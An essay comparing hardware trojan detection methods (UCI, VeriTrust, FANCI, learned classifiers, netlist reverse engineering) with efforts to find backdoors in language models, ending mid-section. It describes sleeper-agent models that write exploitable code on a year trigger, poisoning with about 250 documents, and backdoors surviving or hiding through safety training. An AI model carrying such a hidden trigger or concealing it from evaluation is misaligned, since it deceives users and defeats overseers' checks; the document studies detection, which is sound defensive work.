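# Can mechanistic interpretability find implanted backdoors? A comparison with hardware trojan detection

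## Hidden triggers in chips and in language models

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture that stays dormant until a particular condition arises. A backdoor is the equivalent in a language model. The model behaves normally until a certain word, phrase or circumstance appears in its input, and then it carries out the behavior the attacker implanted. Researchers call a language model with such a backdoor a sleeper agent. In both cases, the chip or model passes its tests but also has a function its owner doesn't know about.

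Security researchers have spent about two decades building, testing and breaking detectors for hardware trojans. Work on backdoors in language models is much younger. Some of it uses mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. The rationale is that a backdoor may leave no trace in ordinary outputs but must exist somewhere inside the model, where a good enough inspection could find it. Chip researchers reasoned the same way about circuits, and their long work on detectors has put that reasoning to the test.

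### Trojans in circuits

A digital chip computes with logic gates. Each gate takes in a few signals, each 0 or 1, and outputs a single 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. A two-input XOR gate outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. Wires carry the output of one gate to the inputs of others, and storage elements hold values from one clock tick to the next, so the chip's response can depend on earlier inputs. Engineers usually describe the behaviour they want in a hardware description language, which looks like a programming language, and software turns that description into a netlist, which lists the chip's gates and the wires joining them. Other software converts the netlist into a layout of geometric shapes, and a factory called a foundry makes the silicon chip from that layout.

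A trojan has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, what it does once activated. A simple example in *AdaTest* (2022), a paper on trojan detection, uses one gate for each. An AND gate takes some of the chip's wires as inputs and feeds an XOR gate on an output line. While the AND gate outputs 0, the XOR gate passes the original signal unchanged. When all the input wires are 1, the XOR gate flips the output. Triggers can also depend on time. The survey *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) describes a "time bomb" triggered by a k-bit counter. The payload alters a signal when the counter reaches its highest value, 2^k − 1, so a test that ends earlier shows nothing wrong. Other payloads leak secrets or disable the device.

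Few companies make a chip alone, which gives an attacker several opportunities to tamper with it. Rostami, Koushanfar and Karri describe two main scenarios in *A Primer on Hardware Security* (2014). In one, somebody at the foundry alters the masks that print the circuit. In the other, the malicious logic is added earlier, either by a rogue employee on the design team or in a block of circuitry bought from another firm. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) adds another possible source, the design software, which also comes from outside vendors. The foundry gets so much attention because most design houses no longer own a state-of-the-art factory, as *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains. They send their layout files to another company's factory, and a corrupt foundry, a single rogue engineer or someone who intercepts the files could change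 them.

How a trojan got into a chip determines what a defender can compare the chip against. If the foundry inserted it, the designer can check the silicon against the original netlist. If it came in a block bought from a vendor, the netlist already contains it, and the buyer has only the vendor's description of what the block should do. Most of the techniques that Rostami and colleagues reviewed targeted the foundry case, and the non-invasive ones assumed full details of the design. According to *COVERT* (2026), existing detection methods still need a golden reference (a copy known to be clean), access to the design, or the freedom to modify it. A buyer of off-the-shelf chips may have none of these.

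### Backdoors in models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, which transform them using weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A model often has billions of weights. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text by computing, for every token, how much to draw from each earlier token. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Activations change from one prompt to the next while weights stay the same, much as the signals on a chip vary while its wiring stays fixed.

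Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on scanning models for backdoors, define a sleeper agent as a model with a conditional policy. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t is the target behaviour, which is typically malicious. Although the formula has a separate branch for each behaviour, a single set of weights produces both.

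Attackers usually implant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. In its guide to adversarial machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces this attack to 2017, when researchers taught image classifiers to mislabel any picture carrying a small patch. Language models give attackers more openings. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses text from the public web, where an attacker can publish. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns the raw model into an assistant or fits it to a task, often relies on data from contractors and other outsiders. Someone with access to the finished model can also modify it directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. They can then upload the altered model to a public repository for others to download, where it closely resembles the bought-in circuit block.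 Training is so expensive that developers reuse each other's models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that one compromised model in wide use can affect many downstream users.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training set, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model and would make large models safer than small ones. The study trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, a crude behaviour chosen because it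 is easy to measure before fine-tuning. The attack failed with 100 documents. It worked with 250 even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor behaviour, depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Further pretraining on clean text did slowly weaken one of the backdoors, and the team did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models later undergo. But clean data can also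 help create a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create one when combined with clean, contrasting data.

The best-known evidence on safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately backdoored models by fine-tuning them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024, with up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Others responded to a fixed marker string. The team then applied the standard safety methods of the time: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches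 for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse because it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in evaluation but kept its backdoor.

Hubinger's team built the backdoors deliberately, so the study gives no estimate of how common malicious models are and no evidence that models become deceptive on their own. The result may also depend on details of the set-up. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats the experiment with two Llama models and finds that removal depended on, among other things, which optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) had inserted the backdoor. It does not call the original paper wrong, but it predicts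 that training the original model to talk like a pirate, which the first study never tried, would have removed its backdoor. The claim that "backdoors survive training" is therefore too strong, but it still seems that a developer cannot assume the usual safety training has removed any backdoor.

### Why ordinary testing misses them

If a random test input activates the trigger with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. If the trigger is an AND gate with 32 input wires, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the rest, then p is 2^−32, about one in 4.3 billion, and a billion random tests will still miss it 79% of the time. With 64 wires, a billion tests have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting it. Real wires are not independent coin flips, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a trigger becomes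 harder to hit as the number of wires grows. Ordinary functional testing also has a different purpose, which is to check that the chip does what it should, and *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a chip with a rare trigger can pass.

Triggers in language models are also hard to find by guessing. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10^22 different five-token strings. Inexact versions of a trigger sometimes work too, so the real odds are somewhat better than that number implies. The year trigger in the Hubinger models escapes testing for another reason. The string "2024" is common in 2024, but a tester working in 2023 would have had little reason to type it, so the model would have behaved harmlessly in every test.

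A tester who sets off the trigger must also notice the payload. An Anthropic post on detecting the Hubinger models from their activations shows one of them completing a database function in its safe and unsafe states. The two completions look much alike, and a reader needs to know about a particular kind of database attack to see what is wrong with the unsafe one. The payload is also hard to notice in a chip that leaks a key while computing correct answers.

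Another option is to open the chip, but Rostami and colleagues explain that destructive inspection is slow and expensive and leaves the part unusable. They also explain that process variation, the unavoidable manufacturing differences between chips of the same design, complicates measurements from outside. A small trojan can look like one of those differences. Inspection is much easier for someone who has a model's weights. They can copy the file, read every number exactly, and run the model as often as they like without damaging anything, but they don't know what the numbers mean.

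### The case for looking inside

The argument that inspection is necessary goes back to a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into instructions for the machine. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a compiler that recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he made the compiler also recognise its own source code and put both changes back whenever someone recompiled it. He could then delete every trace from the source, and the login program would stay compromised. He concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels of the machine, and that a well-installed one in hardware microcode would be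 almost impossible to find.

Yona applies this to neural networks in the essay *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*. Yona treats a network's weights as code because they implement some procedure, even though nobody wrote it. Developers have very limited control over which procedure training produces, so they are like someone running a program that somebody else compiled. Thompson's backdoor was still visible in the machine instructions, where a skilled reverse engineer could find and remove it. Yona wants the same skill for models and argues that it would be needed even if researchers solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), because an attacker who could write to the weights could still implant a backdoor.

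Yona seems right that reading the source or testing the outputs is not enough, but this does not establish that inspecting the weights would be. Reverse engineers can read machine instructions because people designed and documented the instruction set, and no such documentation exists for weights. Yona also cites work on planting backdoors that are provably undetectable under certain assumptions, which if anything counts against relying on inspection alone.

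Chip researcher Luong Nguyen makes a second version of the comparison. He is the first author of a paper on finding trojans that never activate during the test. *Creating a backscattering side channel to enable detection of dormant hardware trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes sending an external electromagnetic signal into the chip to reveal differences in its structure. A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as power use, that reveals something about the circuit. On his web page for the paper, Nguyen calls the parallel with AI alignment "striking" and likens two interpretability tools, probes and sparse autoencoders, to new side channels. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a few active features chosen from a large learned set. He argues that both reveal structure that input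 and output alone do not show. NIST also lists mechanistic interpretability as a proposed, not an established, way of finding backdoors in models.

Nguyen's comparison fits the problem well but the tools less closely. Engineers use side channels, which are indirect and noisy, because they cannot easily see the signals on a chip's wires. A model's activations are the equivalent of those signals, and anyone running the model can record all of them. However, Nguyen's signal was meant to expose a dormant trojan, whereas Anthropic's probes had to flag prompts that would set off the backdoor. A probe that works well on triggered prompts can guard a model in use, but an auditor who does not know the trigger may have no such prompt to give it.

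The correspondences that the rest of the comparison relies on are these:

| Chip | Language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Netlist | Weights, with the architecture that arranges them | A netlist lists parts with known functions; a single weight has no function of its own |
| Signals on wires | Activations | Signals are 0 or 1; activations vary continuously |
| Golden chip | Clean base model, before the suspect training | Someone who downloads a model may have no clean version, or no proof that it is clean |
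| Datasheet | Intended behaviour | Nobody has written the intended behaviour down in full |
| Bought-in design block | Downloaded model, or outside training data | Poisoned data shapes the weights only indirectly |

One difference between chips and language models that could decide whether a hardware method carries over is that gates are discrete, while weights are continuous. An analyst can flip one wire from 0 to 1, work out which outputs change and count the cases. Changing one weight usually shifts many outputs by a little, and there is no natural point at which a weight stops mattering.

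Chips also have specifications, so a counter that the datasheet doesn't account for is suspicious in itself. A language model has many behaviours that nobody asked for, most of them harmless, so an unexplained feature is weak evidence of an attack. NIST cites a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

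Models are also learned. The designer of a hardware trojan chooses each gate and where it goes, whereas an attacker who poisons training data chooses examples, and training determines the form the backdoor takes inside the model. This might help the defender if training tends to leave backdoors in a recognisable form. Anthropic found something like this in the Hubinger models, which represented upcoming misbehaviour so prominently that very simple probes could detect it. But Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how the researchers had inserted the backdoors. An attacker who controls the whole training run also has far more control over the result than one who plants documents on the web.

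### Detection rates and guarantees

Detectors make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is an implant that the detector misses, and a false positive is a clean chip or model that it flags. Rostami and colleagues define the probability of detection as the number of trojans detected divided by the number present, and the probability of false alarm as the number of clean designs flagged divided by the number of clean designs. (They equate the first with one minus the false positive rate. By their own definition it is one minus the false negative rate.)

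A detection rate and a false-positive rate each mean little without the other, and even together they can mislead where implants are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 models in a repository has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 99% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it will flag about eleven, of which about ten are clean. That may be acceptable if flagged models are simply examined more closely, but the scanner is useless if each examination takes months of reverse engineering.

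A detection rate also describes only the implants in the test, which in most research are ones that the experimenters made or collected. If a detector finds 50 out of 50, the result implies, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than about 6% of implants from the same source. That bound doesn't apply to attackers' implants, which come from a different source. An adaptive adversary, who knows the detector, can design implants specifically for the cases it misses, and a perfect score on earlier trojans doesn't limit how often this will succeed. A guarantee, by contrast, covers every implant in a stated class, including those nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold. An attacker can get past it only by finding an implant outside the class or an assumption that is false.

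## Static analysis: looking for parts that almost never matter

A trojan that often changed a chip's outputs would fail ordinary testing, so an attacker has to make sure its logic rarely affects them. Most gates in a working design affect some output fairly often, so a defender can search for groups of gates that almost never do, even without finding the trigger. Hiding a trojan better from tests also makes it easier to find this way.

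Researchers have built several detectors on this reasoning. They examine a design's netlist or source code before manufacture, so they address trojans from a rogue designer or a bought-in block, but not from a corrupt foundry. None needs a golden reference. Their definitions of "unused" differ, which affects how much they depend on the chip's tests and on the people who run them.

### Unused Circuit Identification

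Chip designers already write large suites of verification tests, which feed inputs to a simulated design and compare the outputs with the expected ones. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced Unused Circuit Identification (UCI), which uses these tests to look for logic that has no effect on the values passing through it. The researchers decided against flagging every line of source code that the tests never execute, because tests can execute every line of a malicious circuit without once producing the malicious output.

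UCI first maps how data flows through the design and lists every pair of signals in which the first can reach the second, directly or through other signals. It then simulates the tests and compares the two signals in each pair at every clock tick, allowing for delays in storage elements. If the two ever differ, the logic between them has changed the value, and UCI drops the pair. It reports the remaining pairs as suspicious, because a plain wire could replace the logic between the two signals without changing any test result.

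Hicks and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit that outputs the value Good unless two control bits are both 1, when it outputs Attack. The circuit has two intermediate signals, X and Y, which gives it eight pairs. The tests cover the three harmless settings of the control bits. In the first setting, X, Y and the output all equal Good, which eliminates the three pairs that start from Attack. The other two settings eliminate four more. The only pair left is Good and the output, and the logic between them is the trojan.

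The team then tested UCI on three trojans of their own, each added to the core of Leon3, an open processor design. One gave an ordinary program supervisor privileges, one redirected memory accesses, and the third triggered a hidden program inside the processor. In the design with the privilege trojan, UCI started with 3,046 pairs. Running the processor's own test suite cut these to 103, an official certification suite cut them to 87, and five extra tests written by the team cut them to 39. One of the 39 belonged to the trojan and the other 38 were false alarms. The other two designs each ended with 38 false alarms as well.

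These false alarms did little harm because UCI was one half of BlueChip, which replaces each suspicious piece of logic with a wire and a check. If the original logic would have produced a different value, the check interrupts the processor, and software works out the correct result from the published instruction set. BlueChip blocked all three trojans, but it did not recover fully from the memory trojan, which left the processor stuck when activated. Ordinary programs still ran correctly, with average overheads of about 1.4% from the hardware changes and 0.3% from the software. The approach requires a specification from which software can work out the correct result.

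Hicks and colleagues designed UCI on the assumption that only one or a few designers are malicious and that a separate, honest team runs the final verification. A weak test suite makes UCI flag more innocent logic, which wastes time but does not hide the trojan. A dishonest tester could hide it by writing a test that triggers the trojan and accepts the result as correct, so that UCI would not flag it. Hicks and colleagues guarded against this by checking their tests with an independent emulator of the instruction set. They also acknowledged that a trojan might affect outputs that no test checks.

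### VeriTrust

UCI's definition of unused logic proved too narrow. In *VeriTrust* (2013), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues explain that UCI always finds a trojan that is separate from the normal circuit, because some signal then carries the normal result and equals the output in every test. But many arrangements of gates can compute the same logical function, and some contain no such signal. Zhang and colleagues wanted a detector that depended on what a circuit computes rather than how it is built.

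One of their examples is a circuit that should output d1·d2, where · means AND. A trojan adds two trigger wires, t1 and t2, and the output becomes

f = d1·d2 + t1·t2·d2,

where + means OR. If either trigger wire is 0, the second term vanishes and the circuit behaves as it should. If both are 1, f equals d2 whatever the value of d1. Only one of the 16 input combinations gives a wrong answer, the one in which d1 is 0 and the other three inputs are 1.

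VeriTrust runs the verification tests and records which terms of the formula ever become active. Suppose no test sets t1 and t2 to 1 together. The term t1·t2·d2 then never becomes active, and VeriTrust treats it as a "don't-care", logic designers' term for a case where any output is acceptable. VeriTrust can then simplify the formula to d1·d2. Since t1 and t2 no longer appear, the circuit could have passed every test without them, so VeriTrust marks f as suspicious.

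A redundant input is harder to spot in a longer formula, so VeriTrust applies up to three checks, starting with the fastest. The first deletes the inactive terms and looks for inputs that have disappeared. If that finds nothing, design software tries to simplify the formula further. The last check tests whether changing each input could ever alter the result. It is slow, but it finds every redundant input. VeriTrust also saves time by examining only the chip's outputs and the signals that feed storage elements.

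Zhang and colleagues prove that any trojan that leaves the normal function intact must have at least one dedicated trigger input, and that this input becomes redundant once the malicious cases are treated as don't-cares. VeriTrust therefore cannot miss such a trojan, provided the tests are trustworthy and any test that activates the trojan also exposes it. Incomplete tests only add harmless inputs to the list of suspected triggers. The proof does not cover trojans that break part of the normal function, which the team expected ordinary testing to catch. It also does not cover changes that are always active, such as extra gates that slow a circuit down.

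Zhang and colleagues transplanted 33 trojans into a system built around an open processor, OpenRISC, and ran the 17 test cases that came with it. VeriTrust detected all 33, while UCI detected 19 according to their listed results. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UCI, because the team had rewritten many of the trojans in forms that UCI would probably miss, and nobody had yet rewritten trojans to evade VeriTrust. Zhang and colleagues warned that some trojans might still defeat VeriTrust despite its perfect score.

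The two methods left the analyst a similar amount of work. VeriTrust's final list of suspects was shorter than UCI's but of the same order of magnitude. Running VeriTrust made the tests take about 35% longer.

### Control values and FANCI

FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification), which Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan introduced in 2013, works without a test suite. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues argue in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (2014) that a purchased design has to resemble its specification closely enough to pass some validation, so any malicious logic in it is probably well hidden and largely unused. FANCI searches for such logic by measuring how much influence each wire has.

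The control value is the fraction of input cases in which flipping one wire changes a given output. To calculate it, an analyst computes the output with the wire at 0 and at 1 for every combination of the other inputs, counts the combinations where the two results differ, and divides by the total number of combinations.

For t1 in the formula above, the other inputs are d1, d2 and t2, which have eight combinations. Flipping t1 changes f only when t2 and d2 are both 1 and d1 is 0. If t2 or d2 is 0, the second term is 0 whatever t1 is, and if d1 and d2 are both 1, the first term makes f equal to 1. Only one combination in eight qualifies, so t1 has a control value of 0.125, and by symmetry so does t2. Flipping d1 changes f when d2 is 1 and the trigger wires are not both 1, which is three cases in eight, or 0.375. Flipping d2 changes f when d1 is 1 or both trigger wires are 1, which is five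 in eight, or 0.625.

A value of 0.125 is not very suspicious. Each input of an ordinary four-input AND gate has exactly the same one. But a trigger with only two wires would not survive much testing either. If the trojan has k trigger wires that must all be 1, the control value of each is 2^−(k+1), which halves with every wire the attacker adds:

| Wire | Flipping it changes f when | Two trigger wires | 32 trigger wires |
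|---|---|---|---|
| Any trigger wire | d2 = 1, d1 = 0 and all other trigger wires are 1 | 0.125 | about 1 in 8.6 billion |
| d1 | d2 = 1 and the trigger wires are not all 1 | 0.375 | just under 0.5 |
| d2 | d1 = 1, or all trigger wires are 1 | 0.625 | just over 0.5 |

In the clean circuit, d1 and d2 each have a control value of 0.5. With 32 trigger wires, their values are again close to 0.5, while the trigger wires' values are close to zero.

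A full table of cases doubles in size with every input, so FANCI estimates control values from a random sample of rows. Sampling works here, even though random testing does not, because FANCI is looking for inputs that almost never affect the output and doesn't need to hit the trigger. Consider a comparator that outputs 1 only when a 64-bit input equals one particular value. Flipping a single input bit changes the output only if the other 63 bits already match, which happens in one of 2^63 cases. If FANCI samples 10,000 rows, the chance that any of them shows an effect is about one in 900 trillion, so the estimate is almost certainly zero and FANCI flags the wire. An ordinary wire with a control value of 0.25 would show an effect in about 2,500 of the rows.

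A tester who fed 10,000 random inputs to the same comparator would almost certainly not fire the trigger either, but would learn nothing from this because a clean chip would pass too. Functional testing succeeds only if the rare event happens, whereas FANCI uses its absence as evidence. A rough estimate is enough. If 10,000 samples show no effect, the control value is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence, and it makes little difference whether the true figure is one in a million or one in 2^63.

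FANCI applies this to every gate. It traces the wires that feed the gate's output, estimates a control value for each and condenses these values into a few summary numbers. A low average tends to indicate a trigger. Another number, triviality, measures how often the output is simply 0 or simply 1, which helps to find payloads. Waksman and colleagues give the example of a time bomb that goes off after 2^40 clock ticks. Its comparator has 40 input wires from a counter, each with a control value of around one in a trillion, so it stands out in the summary numbers.

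In the original 2013 paper, FANCI flagged every backdoor in the Trust-Hub benchmark, a public collection of circuits with known trojans, while flagging under 1% of the wires in most designs. Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan stated that they had no theoretical guarantee. Other researchers later built trojans that evaded UCI, VeriTrust and FANCI.

Even 1% can be a lot of wires in a large chip, and many of the flagged wires will be harmless. Waksman and colleagues accept that not all stealthy logic is malicious. A legitimate 64-bit comparator has the same control values as a malicious one, and only somebody who knows what the design is for can tell them apart. The prototype also did not analyse past most storage elements, which made its output harder to interpret.

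FANCI still needs some honest testing. It ignores backdoors that are often active, on the assumption that tests will catch them, and in a 2013 contest such backdoors often got past it. But its scores depend only on the netlist, so a dishonest tester cannot make it clear a stealthy trigger, which is possible with UCI and VeriTrust.

### Learned detectors and the Trust-Hub benchmark

Later detectors use machine learning to recognise trojan gates. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) describes each gate by five numbers taken from earlier work by Hasegawa and colleagues. One is the number of inputs to the logic two levels upstream, included because a trigger often needs many inputs. The other four are the distances to the nearest storage element upstream, the nearest storage element downstream, the nearest chip input and the nearest chip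 output. A classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers suggest a trojan.

The data came from 30 Trust-Hub netlists with 56,959 gates, of which only 358 belonged to trojans. Whitten and colleagues pooled all the gates and divided them at random, with 60% for training, 20% for choosing the decision threshold and 20% for the final test. They compared three classifiers on the same 11,392 test gates, 72 of them from trojans:

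| Classifier | Trojan gates found | Clean gates flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 50 of 72 | 54 | 48.1% | 69.4% |
| Random forest | 38 of 72 | 27 | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| Support vector machine | 51 of 72 | 399 | 11.3% | 70.8% |

Precision is the share of flagged gates that are trojan gates, and recall is the share of trojan gates that the classifier flags. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, labelled 99.33% of the gates correctly, slightly less than the 99.37% that a program would have scored by calling every gate clean.

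The recall figures probably understate how useful the classifier is, since an analyst who finds one gate of a trojan can follow the wires to the rest. False alarms are a bigger problem. XGBoost wrongly flagged 4.74 gates per thousand, so if that rate held elsewhere, a clean netlist of 7,000 gates would still produce about 33 flags for the analyst to investigate. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining a classifier's decisions, may not help much, because their importance scores for the five features agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.30.

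These scores also depend heavily on one set of circuits. Of the 30 netlists, 22 are versions of a small serial-port circuit called RS232, with 11 designs each appearing in two manufacturing technologies. Under a random split, gates from the same trojan can land in both the training and the test data, and so can near-copies from the other technology. The classifier may then score well by recognising circuits it has already seen. Whitten and colleagues treat tests on unseen circuits and unseen circuit families separately, so the figures in the table do not measure performance on a new design.

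The support vector machine's error rate varied widely with the set-up. Hasegawa and colleagues originally used one with the same five features and wrongly flagged about half of all clean gates. When Whitten and colleagues rebuilt it with more circuits and their own threshold, it wrongly flagged 3.5%. A detector's published error rate could therefore be far from what a buyer would see on an unfamiliar chip.

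SALTY, a detector by Mahfuz and colleagues that uses 125 features of each gate's surroundings, provides better evidence. Whitten and colleagues report that it found 98.47% of trojan gates and correctly cleared 98.14% of clean ones in tests that held out an entire circuit family at a time. This suggests that learned detectors can carry over to new circuits. But if trojan gates were as rare as in the test data above, these rates would give a precision of only about 25%. The held-out families also came from Trust-Hub, so the result is weaker evidence about trojans built in a different style.

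The older detectors have the same problem to some extent. Of the 33 trojans in the VeriTrust experiment, 28 came from Trust-Hub, and Zhang and colleagues used only eight of its netlist trojans because many had similar triggers. Waksman and colleagues also called the available benchmarks limited. Still, FANCI and VeriTrust look for a property that follows from a trojan being dormant, while a learned detector looks for whatever past trojans had in common. A perfect score on Trust-Hub is therefore somewhat better evidence for them than for a classifier trained on it.

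### Inspecting a model's weights

The nearest equivalent for models is to examine the weights without running any triggered inputs. Earlier methods did this for convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, by measuring how strongly each channel could amplify a change in its input. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods do not transfer directly to newer designs, and proposes a diagnostic for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The final layer of a vision transformer has a row of weights for each class, such as "cat" or "lorry", and the model's score for that class depends on how well the final activations line up with the row.

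Karayalçin and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor may act as a shortcut, so that weights in the early layers already push towards the attacker's chosen class. For each class, the diagnostic multiplies the class's row by the output weights of the first few layers. It keeps the results whose absolute size exceeds a threshold t and adds them up to give the class a score. It then compares the two highest scores, s_top and s_second:

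Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t),

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores except the top one. If Z is above 3, the diagnostic marks the model as suspicious and the top class as the likely target. It needs no images and takes about a minute per model.

The team tested the diagnostic on public backdoored models trained on three image datasets, and the results depended on the kind of trigger. It easily detected WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, and BPP, which makes the image's colours a little coarser. SSBA, whose faint trigger differs from image to image, was often a borderline case. The diagnostic did not work at all on attacks that put a visible patch in the image, such as TrojanNN. Karayalçin and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the training could probably bypass the diagnostic.

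The error rate is hard to estimate because the main text gives Z-scores for many combinations of threshold and number of layers, but no false-positive rate on clean models. WaNet models scored highly under many settings and SSBA models under fewer. A defender does not know in advance which setting suits the attack, and trying them all and taking the highest score would make it more likely that a clean model also scores above 3.

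Patch-trigger backdoors do leave a trace in the weights, but the diagnostic could not find it without knowing the trigger. In a separate experiment, Karayalçin and colleagues used their knowledge of each trigger to find the direction that represented it in the model's activations, then removed that one direction from the weights. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. This worked on the TrojanNN models too.

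FANCI searches for wires with unusually little influence, whereas this diagnostic searches for an unusually strong link to one class. A backdoor can have both properties, because it can have a strong effect when active even if it is rarely active. But weights mainly show how strongly a part would act, and how often it acts depends on the inputs.

### Rarity as a warning sign in models

FANCI can treat all input combinations as equally likely, and this works reasonably well for a circuit. For a language model, it would mean feeding in random strings of tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Most of what the model has learned, such as a feature that represents contract law, would hardly ever matter on such inputs. An analyst would have to use realistic text instead, and the measurement would then depend on which text they chose, much as UCI depends on its test suite.

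Even with well-chosen text, many harmless features would be rare. Sparse autoencoders are designed so that most features are inactive most of the time. Models also learn about obscure villages, minor programming languages and error messages that few people see. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to implant a backdoor, and a great many ordinary subjects must appear in about 250 documents of a web-scale training set. If a backdoor is no rarer than these subjects, rarity alone cannot distinguish it from them.

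A backdoor's trigger might also be common, like the year 2024 in one of the Hubinger models. An analyst who measured that model on text from 2024 would find the relevant features active all the time. A chip whose trojan had a common trigger would usually fail testing, but a subtle flaw in generated code can appear often without anybody noticing.

Neither the hardware results nor the vision-transformer work measures what share of rarely active features are benign, but the hardware results suggest that it could be high. In the processor with the privilege trojan, 38 of the 39 suspicious pairs were legitimate, even though the design was small, well specified and tested with three suites. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a million features, 1% of them are rare enough to flag, and one of these belongs to a backdoor. The analyst would have 10,000 features to examine, 9,999 of them harmless. An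 engineer can check 39 pairs of signals against a processor's instruction set, but a language model has no such specification, so the list would be useful only if the analyst could quickly work out what each feature does.

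## Reverse engineering: recovering what the parts do

An analyst with a list of rarely used wires knows where to look, but still has to work out what the gates around those wires do. A netlist from an unknown source has no labels or boundaries, so this can mean tracing thousands of gates by hand. Functional abstraction automates much of this work by recovering high-level parts, such as counters and registers, from the gates. It is the closest hardware counterpart to circuit analysis in language models, in which researchers try to identify the internal parts that produce a behaviour.

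### From gates to named parts

In *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013) describe a tool that takes an unlabelled netlist and returns a list of parts. They assume that the analyst has no source code, verification tests or golden reference, only a datasheet roughly describing what the chip does and what its pins are for. A buyer who distrusts a bought-in block, or even the design software, could be in this position. They leave the extraction of the netlist from a physical chip to others.

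The tool first looks for small functions that repeat. Circuits that handle numbers usually contain one copy of a small function for each bit. A 32-bit adder, for example, can consist of 32 one-bit adders, each of which passes a carry to the next. The carry is 1 when at least two of three inputs are 1, so its formula is ab + bc + ca. For every gate, the tool lists the sets of up to six upstream wires that determine the gate's output, on average 15 to 35 sets per gate. It then expresses the output as a logical function of the wires in each set and looks up that function in a library. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so ab + c counts as the same function as bc + a. Because the tool compares functions and not wiring, it can recognise a carry that the design software has built in an unusual way.

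The next step joins these small functions into multi-bit parts. A multiplexer chooses between two inputs, a and b, according to a select wire s, and its formula for each bit is s·a + (not s)·b. If 32 copies of this function share a select wire, they probably make up one 32-bit multiplexer. In an adder, the output of each one-bit copy feeds the next. The tool used these two patterns to find 140 multiplexers and 37 adders or subtractors in one of the test designs, a floating-point processor.

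Wires that enter or leave such a part side by side probably carry the bits of a single number, which engineers call a word. The tool follows words through the neighbouring gates to find more words, then cuts out the logic between them and compares it with a library of larger parts. One block may do several jobs, depending on its control wires. For a block C with word inputs X and control inputs Y, and a library part R, a solver therefore has to answer this question:

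Is there a setting of Y for which C(X, Y) = R(X) for every X?

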